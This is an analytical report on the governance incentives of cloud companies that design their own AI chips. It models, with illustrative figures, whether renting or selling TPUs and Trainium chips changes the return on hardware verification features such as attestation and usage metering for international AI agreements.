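# Governance incentives of cloud companies that design their own AI chips

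## In-house AI chips, merchant vendors and verification features

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each design their own artificial intelligence (AI) chips and use them mainly in data centres that they run themselves. Nvidia and AMD sell the AI chips they design. This difference may matter for AI governance. If governments agree to limit or report the training of very capable AI systems, each will want evidence that the others are keeping the agreement. Some of that evidence could come from the chips, if their designers build in the means to produce it. It is unclear whether a company that runs its own chips has stronger reasons to do this than a company that sells them, and the answer depends in part on who designs, makes, owns and uses the chips.

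### From design to data centre

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel, and an AI accelerator is a chip built to do them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, one accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 on its release in 2022. The largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

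Several companies share the work of making an AI chip. The designer works out the circuits and sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a fabrication plant, or fab. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the design work for a leading chip at a year or longer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them, and joins each one to fast memory that mostly comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Chinese designer Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Finally, an operator installs the chips in servers, supplies the power and the network, and decides which programs run.

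Nvidia and AMD are merchant vendors, companies whose main business is selling chips. When a merchant vendor sells an accelerator, someone else takes custody of it, meaning physical possession and day-to-day operation. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres at very large scale. They are also in-house designers, because they design accelerators mainly for their own data centres and usually keep custody of the chips.

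The accounts look different as well. For an Nvidia chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database records the price that a customer pays. For a Google chip it records what Google pays its suppliers. An in-house designer therefore gains chiefly from cheaper computing, which it can use itself or rent out. Google's own estimate, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), is that its seventh-generation chip costs about 44% less to own and run than the comparable Nvidia hardware. ("ASIC" stands for application-specific integrated circuit, a chip for one kind of job.)

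### The four chip families

Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is the most mature and most numerous of the four families. The seventh generation, Ironwood, links up to 9,216 chips into one machine. Google announced the eighth in April 2026, with one chip for training (8t) and one for inference (8i) (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). In November 2026 it added two more systems, the 8tx and the 8i Max (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page describes the 8i Max as a system for very long inputs and the 8tx as one for confidential inference. Google divides its computing power among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, products such as Search, and Google Cloud customers, who can rent TPUs by the hour. A sixth-generation chip cost $2.70 an hour in May 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in October 2025 to use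 up to one million TPUs. In 2026 Google also began to sell TPU systems outright.

Amazon's AI chips are called Trainium. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, develops them for Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The current generation is Trainium3, which AWS opened to customers in December 2025 in servers of up to 144 chips. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that AWS expects the first Trainium4 servers to enter production in the second half of 2027. Anthropic is also a very large user of Amazon's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that an AWS site in Indiana was running roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic by October 2025. OpenAI has a deal with AWS for 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Outside companies can rent the chips through AWS, and Amazon plans to sell them from late 2027.

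Microsoft's Maia has had a harder start. Microsoft reportedly designed the first version, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and never ran production AI services on it at scale. Staff turnover and design changes requested by OpenAI then delayed Maia 200 by about six months. Microsoft deployed that chip in January 2026. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware found it running in a Des Moines data centre, serving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. Microsoft operates these services, so outsiders who used them were using Maia indirectly, without renting the chip itself.

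Meta's chip is the MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026 Meta had installed hundreds of thousands of them for inference on Facebook and Instagram. Two generations, MTIA 100 and 200, were already in service, and in March 2026 Meta announced four more for deployment through 2027, or about one new chip every six months. Nobody outside Meta could rent an MTIA, because Meta has no cloud division. It is the only one of the four companies without one, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database.

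### Design partners and the fab

Outside chip companies do some of the work on hyperscalers' "in-house" chips. Broadcom, a US company, has worked with Google on seven generations of TPU since 2014 and also has Meta as a customer. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, shared the work on Google's Ironwood TPU. Marvell, another US company, has worked with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on Maia. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, Broadcom and Marvell together hold about 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips.

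These partners supply technology and chips as well as advice. Broadcom has its own technique for stacking several pieces of silicon and joining them to memory, and it delivers chips in quantity. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026 that the company had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i. Some shipments are for Anthropic rather than Google, according to Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, whose comments on Ironwood deliveries are quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

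All four hyperscalers depend on TSMC to fabricate their chips and package them with memory. Packaging is now the tighter limit. In 2026 Nvidia held roughly 60% of TSMC's capacity for the packaging method these chips need, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%.

A new function that needs its own circuits must be in the design before the layout files go to TSMC, or wait for the next generation of chips. A function that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, can be added to machines that are already running. A foreign government that relied on evidence from a TPU would have to trust Broadcom and TSMC as well as Google, because either supplier could in principle have inserted a hidden flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study largely from the research institute RAND, lists untrusted suppliers among the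 severe security problems of any check that runs on the chip itself.

### How much of the world's AI compute runs on in-house chips

The most detailed public estimates of computing power come from Epoch AI and describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. An Ironwood TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

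Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 4.5 million. These figures imply a world total near 20 million, of which TPUs make up about a fifth. Nvidia's chips make up over 66%, which leaves about 14% for Trainium, AMD and Huawei together. The in-house share, meaning TPUs plus Trainium, is therefore between a fifth and a third, and must be below a third because AMD and Huawei account for some of that 14%. Near a quarter is a fair guess, though Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium figures than in those for any other designer.

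The estimate includes all delivered chips, even those that have not been switched on or have since gone out of service. It uses speeds from specification sheets, which can differ considerably from speeds in use. It also omits Maia and MTIA because, according to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Since Meta has hundreds of thousands of MTIAs, the true in-house share is probably a little higher than estimated.

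TPU output has grown quickly since then. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. That quarter added about half as much TPU compute as existed in total at the end of 2025. The compute that all designers add each quarter has been growing by about 26% a quarter (doubling about every nine months), so TPUs very likely gained share in that quarter, though a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

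Most of the compute that hyperscalers own still comes from Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's count, five US hyperscalers (the four in-house designers plus Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They also accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's notes on method. Nvidia had supplied most of the AI compute at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and all three plan to keep buying from it. Haranas reported that AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia chips over the next two years. Meta agreed in February 2026 to take "millions" of Nvidia chips, which it uses to train its most advanced models, while MTIA handles inference. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company will keep buying from both Nvidia and AMD.

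A new verification feature on a hyperscaler's own chips would cover only part of its fleet. That part could approach four fifths at Google but would be less than half at the other three. At Meta, the feature would also miss the training of frontier models, the activity that an AI agreement would be most likely to address. In-house and merchant chips may also come to work on the same job. Amazon has designed Trainium4 to connect with Nvidia's chips in mixed clusters, where a record from the Trainium chips would describe only part of the work.

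### Provers, verifiers and a simple case

Suppose that two states, A and B, agree to report every training run above a certain size. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a similar scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. State A reports two runs for the year, and State B wants to know whether A left any out.

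In this case, State A is the prover, which must show that it follows the rule, and State B is the verifier, which checks. The roles reverse when B's data centres are inspected. Much of A's evidence would have to come from the company that operates the data centre, so a hyperscaler would be on the prover's side even though it had not signed the treaty.

B cannot tell by counting chips whether the rule applies. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, to take an illustrative number, a full Ironwood machine of 9,216 chips, which can perform at most 4.25 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, would need at least about 2.35 million seconds, or 27 days, to reach it. At half speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, it would need 54 days. The same machine could spend those 54 days answering search queries and never come under the rule. Both uses look the same from outside the building, so B needs evidence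 of what the chips did.

Baker and colleagues divide this kind of verification into two parts, and both apply here. State B has to check that state A's declared runs were what A says they were, and that there were no undeclared runs, either in spare hours at a data centre B knows about or at one it doesn't. B has to do this without seeing A's models, data or code, because neither state would sign an agreement that let its rival copy them.

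A verification feature is a function of a chip, its firmware or its server that gives an outside party evidence of where the chip is or what it is used for. The main kinds are these:

- Location verification shows roughly where a chip is, for example from how quickly it answers a server at a known place, since no signal travels faster than light.
- Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded.
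- Usage metering keeps a running measure of how much work a chip has done, which B could compare with the total that A's declared activities should have needed.
- Signed workload records are logs of the programs a chip has run, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes.

In the two-state case, location verification would help B confirm that chips are in the data centres A has declared, and usage metering would help it notice a gap in the accounts. B would learn little from either about the content of a declared run, and would need attestation and workload records for that.

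On-chip features are one of six approaches to verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Two others attach separate devices to the chips, namely taps on the network between them and sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Some on-chip functions that could serve verification are already common because they protect against hackers. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip checks and the attached devices until research has advanced considerably. Experts disagree widely about how far off a robust version is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that some estimate production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think hardware checks between states will never work.

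## How renting or selling chips changes the return on a verification feature

Even if engineers can make a robust verification feature, chip designers will have to decide whether it is worth building. The potential gains and losses are different for a company that rents out its chips than for one that sells them. The difference is easiest to see by calculating the return on a single chip.

### The return per chip

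Over a chip's working life, the return on a verification feature is roughly:

Return = V + G − C − (d × M)

- V, the own-use value, is what the feature is worth to the designer in running its own machines. It might help to detect theft, tampering or a failing part.
- G, the outside gain, is what regulators or customers give the designer for having the feature, such as a faster licence or a higher price.
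- C is the cost of designing the feature and keeping it up to date, divided by the number of chips.
- d is the share of demand that the designer loses because some customers do not want the feature.
- M is the margin on each chip, meaning the income it brings in minus the cost of making it and, if the designer rents it out, of running it.

A verification feature's own-use value depends on who holds the chip. Fortune (2025) reported that Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, continuously monitors the health of the Trainium chips in AWS data centres and sets their voltages and frequencies. Its staff can act on a warning from a chip, and Amazon bears the loss if the chip fails or disappears. At $2.70 an hour, the price of a sixth-generation TPU in May 2026, a feature that prevented 30 hours of lost rental over a chip's life would be worth about $80. When Nvidia sells a chip, the buyer gets that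 benefit. Nvidia might recover part of it by charging more, which the formula counts under G.

Some customers value evidence about the machines they use. In November 2026 Google added two TPU configurations, partly because customers had asked for protection of sensitive data during processing, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026). But these customers want assurance about their own data, and would not necessarily pay for evidence that a foreign government could use. Regulators might equally reward companies that rent out chips and companies that sell them, although export rules could make the reward larger for a company that depends on selling chips abroad.

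The cost of designing a verification feature falls per chip as volume rises. If the design costs $50 million, that is $250 a chip over 200,000 chips and $25 a chip over 2 million. Selling chips as well as renting them spreads this cost over more chips. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, gave economies of scale as one reason for selling TPUs. Upkeep probably costs more for chips that are sold, because a company can update every machine in its own fleet but has to support old firmware on customers' machines it cannot reach.

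Lost demand is the hardest term to estimate. A customer who rents a chip has already accepted that another company runs the machine and can measure much of what it does, so letting an outsider check some of this adds only a little exposure. A customer who buys chips is often paying for control and has more reason to object. Amazon also stands to lose less than Nvidia when a customer rejects its chip because of the feature. A customer who won't rent a Trainium chip can still rent an Nvidia chip from AWS, which earns Amazon some income, whereas one who rejects an Nvidia chip may buy from AMD, which earns Nvidia nothing.

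### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company that rents out its chips and a company that sells them are considering the same verification feature. For each company, the feature would cost $100 a chip and earn $100 a chip from regulators or customers. Both companies have a margin of $20,000.

| | Renter | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Own-use value | +$80 | $0 |
| Gain from regulators or customers | +$100 | +$100 |
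| Design and upkeep | −$100 | −$100 |
| Lost demand × margin | 0.2% × $20,000 = −$40 | 1% × $20,000 = −$200 |
| Return per chip | +$40 | −$200 |

On a million chips, the renter gains $40 million and the seller loses $200 million.

Now suppose that one company uses a single design for the chips it rents out and the chips it sells, and that it sells a share *s* of the total. The feature's average return per chip is 40(1 − *s*) − 200*s*, or 40 − 240*s*. Because the loss on each chip sold cancels the gain on five rented chips, the feature loses money overall once the company sells more than one chip in six. A company that cared only about this return would then leave the feature out of the rented chips too.

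The company could get around this by putting the feature in every chip and switching it off in the ones it sells. Suppose a sold chip still carries half the cost, $50, but earns no outside gain and loses no demand. The average return is then 40(1 − *s*) − 50*s*, and the company can sell up to 44% of its chips before the return turns negative. Some buyers might doubt that the feature was really off. A more serious problem for an AI agreement is that a verifier would get nothing from the sold chips, and a developer who wanted to avoid verification could buy chips instead of renting them.

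### Which assumptions drive the result

The renter does better than the seller by $240 a chip in the example. Of this, $160 comes from the difference in lost demand and $80 from own-use value. The demand figures of 0.2% and 1% are guesses without sales data behind them, so two thirds of the gap rests on the weakest numbers. Other assumptions matter as well:

| Change to the example | Renter | Seller | Share sold at which the average return is zero |
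|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +$40 | −$200 | 17% |
| Seller also loses only 0.2% of demand | +$40 | −$40 | 50% |
| No own-use value | −$40 | −$200 | None: always negative |
| Outside gain of $300 for both | +$240 | $0 | 100% |
| Margin of $6,750 for both | +$67 | −$68 | 50% |
| Margin of $39,000 for the renter only | +$2 | −$200 | 1% |
| Shortage of chips, so no lost demand | +$80 | $0 | 100% |

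The $20,000 margin is too high for at least one in-house designer. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price of a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000 and that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 at about $53,000, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). A $20,000 margin would be about 38% of Nvidia's price but 80% to 100% of Amazon's. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes the Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak, who assumed a gross margin of 30% for TPUs. Applied to $22,500, the middle of the Trainium3 range, that percentage gives a margin of $6,750. At that margin, Amazon could sell about half its chips before the average return turned negative.

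Cloud companies that sell their own chips at low margins give up less profit with each lost sale than Nvidia does. Amazon seems likely to be one of them. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes merchant vendors' markups as huge and as Amazon's opportunity to compete. Amazon may raise its prices if its chips sell well, and each lost customer would then cost it more.

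A renter's margin may be higher than a seller's, because rent comes in for years. At $2.70 an hour, a chip that never stood idle and never fell in price would bring in about $118,000 over five years. Alphabet reported an operating margin of 32.9% for Google Cloud in the first quarter of 2026, which would leave about $39,000 of that. Losing 0.2% of demand would then cost $78 a chip, almost exactly the own-use value. This calculation is crude because rental prices drop as chips age and the 32.9% covers everything Google Cloud sells. Still, it suggests that assuming equal margins overstates the renter's return on the feature.

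Shortages help both companies because if one customer refuses the feature, another will take the chip, and the designer loses very little revenue. Pichai said in April that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in the company's 2026 shareholder letter that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3, which had just begun to ship. But a new circuit would reach customers only with a later generation of chips, so a designer would have to guess whether there will still be a shortage by then.

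The $80 of own-use value may also be too high. Annapurna can already read the health of Amazon's chips, and it does not need a cryptographic signature to trust its own measurements. V should include only what the verification feature adds to the monitoring an operator already does, which might be close to nothing. The renter would then lose $40 a chip. But the cost should likewise include only what the feature adds. If most of the necessary parts are already in the chip for other reasons, and opening them up to an outside verifier costs $20 instead of $100, the renter again gains $40 a chip. A renter's advantage may therefore come more from having already paid for much of the feature than from valuing it more highly.

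### Google's sales of TPU systems

Google began selling chips in 2026, so it no longer fits a common argument for expecting more from in-house designers, which is that they rent out computing and do not sell chips.

On 29 April Pichai told investors that Google would begin delivering TPUs to a select group of customers for their own data centres. He said demand was growing among AI laboratories, financial trading firms and users of high-performance computing. When asked how Google chose between selling and renting, he said much of the business would still be infrastructure supplied through Google Cloud, but some customers, such as those in capital markets, wanted the hardware on their own premises. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expected a small part of the revenue from these sales in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. Google Cloud's $462 billion backlog already included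 the orders, but most of it was ordinary cloud contracts.

The first machines reached customers in the second quarter, and Google recorded its first revenue from them. Ghoshal (2026) noted in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Ashkenazi did not name the buyers or describe the terms. Google was still keeping most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out. Pichai said the first priority was to give Google's own frontier AI work the computing power it needed.

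Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth by the third quarter. The division's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, though its ordinary cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of that. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers, that they start on Google's cloud, and that he expected strong demand from customers moving on to TPU systems.

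Google also reaches customers through a partnership with Oracle, another large cloud provider, and an agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure company. Both companies offer TPU systems to their own customers. IEEE ComSoc also reports that Google sells TPUs through a cloud computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, and directly to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore rents some TPUs from Google and buys others.

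In August 2026, Nowak expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of the year, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, worth $84 billion, and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. At a generous 2,000 watts per chip, including networking and cooling, the 2027 sales would be roughly 1.6 million chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping TPUs at a rate of about 3.2 million a year.

| TPU output in 2027 | Chips sold, on Nowak's forecast | Share sold |
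|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million (Broadcom's third-quarter 2026 rate) | 1.6 million | 50% |
| 6.4 million (twice that rate) | 1.6 million | 25% |
| 9.6 million (three times that rate) | 1.6 million | 17% |

Google's chip output would have to triple for the share it sells to fall to one in six. Output will surely grow, but probably by less than that, so if Nowak is about right, Google will sell more than one in six of its chips in 2027. Whether this would make a verification feature unprofitable depends mostly on the margin. It would at $20,000 a chip, but at $6,750 the feature would stay profitable until Google sold about half its chips, and Google would probably sell less than that.

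### Amazon's plan, and the position of Microsoft and Meta

In about six months, Amazon went from saying it might sell its AI chips to saying it intended to. In the shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that Amazon's chips, including its processors and network cards, had an annual revenue rate of over $20 billion, all from renting them out through the cloud. He estimated that the rate would be about $50 billion if Amazon sold the year's output to AWS and other companies, and thought it "quite possible" that Amazon would one day sell racks of chips. On the second-quarter call, he saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centres that Amazon does not operate (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). In October, he said that Amazon intended to do so late in 2027. Amazon had not disclosed prices, customers or specifications (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium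 Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027*).

The first Trainium products for sale will be complete, ready-to-use systems. TechSpot reported that Amazon's engineers were testing the chips in data centres that AWS had not built and checking whether they worked with different kinds of networking equipment. Until now Amazon could design Trainium assuming that AWS would run it. A verification feature that relied on AWS's own network or management servers would need similar work before it could function elsewhere.

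Amazon's reorganisation may also affect the return. According to Xie and colleagues, Amazon moved Annapurna into a separate organisation in December 2025, with its own profit and loss account and a manager who reports to Jassy instead of the head of AWS. In the example, AWS would get the $80 of own-use value because it runs the machines, while Annapurna would pay to design the feature and would lose money when outside buyers refused it. Unless Jassy overruled Annapurna or had AWS pay for the work, Annapurna's accounts would look more like the seller's column than the renter's.

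Amazon's chip sales are hard to predict, though Jassy has described them as a multibillion-dollar business. If they came to $5 billion a year at $22,500 a chip, Amazon would sell about 220,000 chips a year. On the October call, he said that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to a Chinese-language report (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That is about 2.25 million a year, including an unknown number from Nvidia. If half were Trainium chips, the 220,000 sold would be about one in six of all Trainium chips installed by AWS or sold.

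Microsoft and Meta still follow the older pattern of using their chips for services they operate themselves. Their customers do not choose the chip and mostly don't know which one they are using, so a verification feature would reduce demand by almost nothing. With the other numbers unchanged, their return in the example would be +$80. But no outside customer would pay for the feature on an MTIA, so Meta's gain would have to come from regulators alone. These companies also make fewer chips, so each chip carries more of the design cost. If that cost rose from $100 to $200 a chip, the return would be −$20.

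### What changes hands in a sale

Custody of a chip, meaning possessing and running it, determines who can produce evidence about its use or interfere with that evidence. Custody is easy to confuse with ownership, a legal right to the chip, because the same party usually has both.

When AWS rents out a Trainium chip in its own data center, it controls the software, the measurements and physical access to the machine. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025) covered the launch of AWS AI Factories, which divide that control. The customer provides the building and the power, and AWS installs and runs the machines, so AWS controls the software and the measurements while the customer controls physical access. The service suits customers, including some European ones, that want their computing on local premises. Amazon still gets the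 value of using a verification feature itself, as it does when it rents out chips in its own data centers, but AI Factory customers care about control and may dislike the feature nearly as much as a chip buyer would.

A buyer can also own a system and pay another company to run it. A verifier that had only the bill of sale would then go to the buyer for evidence rather than to the company that runs the system.

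An outright sale gives the buyer physical access, so the buyer can open the server, move it to another building or attach instruments to the circuit board. The fleet telemetry (measurements of the machines' power, use and errors) goes to the buyer's computers, and the designer sees only what the buyer sends back.

A chip's designer commonly keeps the secret key that signs new firmware, and the chip will not run firmware without that signature. The designer therefore still controls which versions can run after a sale, but the buyer decides when to install an update and can put it off indefinitely. A company that sells its chips can add a verification function to new machines and offer it for old ones, but it cannot switch the function on across the machines customers already have. In-house designers can do this for the chips in their own data centres, which may be the most useful result of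 keeping them.

Suppose again that State B asks whether State A has reported all its large training runs, and that Google has sold TPUs to one of the data centres in question. If Google were running those machines, it could search its own records for a run that used thousands of chips for several weeks. After a sale, it could say how many chips it delivered and where, and perhaps which updates the buyer had downloaded. State B would have to get any other information from the buyer or from the chips.

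A contract can give some of this back to the designer. The buyer could promise to install updates within a month, send telemetry, ask before moving or reselling the machines, and admit inspectors. Software gives the designer further leverage. Kurian described a TPU system as a combination of hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking. Compilers translate an AI model into instructions for the chip, and a buyer that wants to run new kinds of models efficiently will probably want new compiler versions. Google could supply those only to machines that report their status. It could also run the software itself as a managed service in the buyer's building, which would be close to an AI Factory.

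These arrangements work well against a buyer that values the relationship. They are weaker against a government, which could order a company in its territory to stop reporting. The machines would keep running on their existing software. Getting a buyer to agree may also be expensive, because every right the designer keeps takes away some of the control the buyer wanted. In the example, each additional 0.2% of lost demand costs the seller $40 a chip, so a telemetry clause worth $40 a chip to the designer would bring no net gain if it drove away two buyers in a thousand. Since Google did not describe the terms of its first sales and Amazon has not yet made any, it is unclear which rights either company will try to keep.

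### Whether a few large buyers are easier to track

Even if they accept all this, defenders of the original premise could reply that Google's sales are very different from an open market. Google began with a select group of buyers, and it has at most hundreds of significant TPU customers. These customers start on Google's cloud, so Google knows them before it sells them hardware. It sells a system with its own optical network, which is much harder to hide or resell than a single card. A merchant vendor's chips, by contrast, may pass through server makers and distributors before they reach a user.

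If 1.6 million sold chips sit at 50 sites and inspecting each site costs $1 million a year, inspections would cost $50 million a year, or about $31 a chip. Over five years that comes to $156 a chip, which is more than the $100 the feature itself costs but well below the seller's full cost of $300, which includes $200 of lost demand. If the only goal is to confirm where chips are, visiting a few dozen sites might work as well as location verification, and it would need no new technology.

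Counting chips would still not reveal unreported training runs, and Google would have no usage records for chips at a customer's site.

Google knows who buys its chips, but it did not name its first buyers even to its shareholders, and a foreign verifier would start with less information than those shareholders have. A government could require a register of sales, but it would need regular updating. Amazon estimates the useful life of chips and servers at five to six years, and they could change hands in that time.

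The number of buyers is also growing. Oracle, Crux AI and the Blackstone venture can now supply Google's TPUs to their own customers, whom Google may not know. Amazon has brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to work out a sales strategy for its chips. The market is still small enough to track, but both companies are trying to expand it.

Having few buyers may also make it harder to introduce a feature. With a thousand small customers, losing 1% of demand means losing ten customers. If ten equal customers take all the chips, a single refusal removes 10% of demand and costs $2,000 a chip at the example's margin, or $675 at the lower one. No designer would risk that for a gain of $100. Large AI laboratories such as Anthropic could make this kind of threat. They could equally use their bargaining power to ask for the feature, if they expected to have to prove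 something about their own training runs.

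## What the attestation in cloud fleets already proves, and to whom

A verification feature costs less to add if most of its parts are already in the machine. Cloud companies already use attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the machine's state. How much existing attestation saves them depends on whether the statement covers the accelerator or only the server around it, and on whether anyone outside the company can check it.

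### How attestation works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key in a protected part of the machine and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can recognise the machine's signature, but only the machine can produce it.
2. When the machine starts, the protected part takes a hash of the first program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The first program then takes a hash of the second, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this measured boot.
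3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, or nonce. The machine signs a report containing the nonce and the hashes. Because the number is new, an old report won't pass as a current one.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of software it has already decided to accept.

The machine usually combines the hashes in a few registers, using the rule

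R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If a machine loads firmware, then a boot loader, then an operating system, the final value depends on all three and on their order. A malicious program that loads third can add to the register, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate an addition that would restore the value of an honest machine.

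Everything in the attestation report depends on the root of trust, the component that holds the key and takes the first measurement. Nothing else in the machine checks this component. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that a hardware root of trust is hard to tamper with but also hard to repair, so it should be as small and simple as possible.

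Secure boot, which stops a chip from running unsigned firmware, is a simpler check than attestation. It needs only a public key, which doesn't have to be kept secret. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted that key could sign false reports.

### What a valid report establishes

A valid attestation report shows which software a machine with a certified key loaded when it last started, and that the machine was running when the verifier's challenge arrived. It does not show whether the software has flaws, where the machine is, or whether the operator has other machines that never report.

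An attestation report may also show little about what the machine did after starting. The measurements in Amazon's system reflect the initial boot state, according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*. (An AMI, or Amazon Machine Image, is the package of software that a rented machine starts from.) The report's usefulness therefore depends on how much that software allows the machine to do. Amazon advises customers who want a locked environment to leave out remote login, make storage read-only and accept only authenticated requests. A report on such a package reveals a good deal about what the machine can do later, but a report on a general-purpose package that accepts any job reveals almost nothing.

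In the two-state case, State B wants to know whether State A has left out a training run that would occupy a 9,216-chip machine for 54 days. Suppose B trusts the machine's keys, sends the machine a challenge at a random moment every day and requires an answer within seconds. If the hidden run needed different boot software, A would have to avoid detection at 54 challenges. If A loaded that software for only half of each day, the run would take 108 days, and the chance of avoiding detection at every challenge would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁸, effectively zero.

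But A probably wouldn't need different boot software. The same operating system and drivers can run a declared inference service and later an undeclared training job, and both would produce the same valid report.

### Google's Titan chip and Private AI Compute

Google's root of trust is Titan, a security chip that it designed. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Titan is deployed across Google's fleet and protects the boot process and the hardware platform. But even when a server has a Titan chip, the attestation doesn't necessarily cover the server's accelerators.

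Google extended its security architecture to TPU hardware with the sixth generation, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on personal data from users' devices, such as messages and screen contents, and aims to hide that data from everyone else, including Google. It relies on confidential computing, which keeps data in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, usually encrypted in memory, while a program works on it.

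A user's device first checks a front-end server, which has an AMD processor with this kind of protection. The front-end server opens encrypted channels to the other servers, including the TPU servers that run the model. Servers attest to each other before they exchange data, and a server that fails attestation gets no credentials.

The TPU servers are inside the attested boundary. Google calls them a "hardened TPU platform" and says their properties are comparable to those of a typical trusted execution environment. It also says that nobody can log in to them to run arbitrary programs. The attestation covers everything from the first changeable code to the operating system, using keys bound to Titan. Google does not say whether the TPU has its own key or whether Titan signs for the whole server.

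Outsiders can check only part of this. Google compares the TPU servers' reports with internal reference values and issues the servers' credentials through an internal service. The user's device checks the first server and relies on the rest of the chain. Google does list hashes of the application programs in a public ledger, and the security firm NCC Group has audited the design. An outsider could therefore confirm that Google had listed a program, but could not independently confirm that a particular TPU server was running it. As of November 2025, Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

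The TPU 8tx is meant for customers with sensitive data. According to *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026), it uses the same silicon as the 8t training chip, and Google says the protection barely reduces speed. Google apparently did not need a new accelerator to offer this protection, although the 8t may already have contained the necessary circuits.

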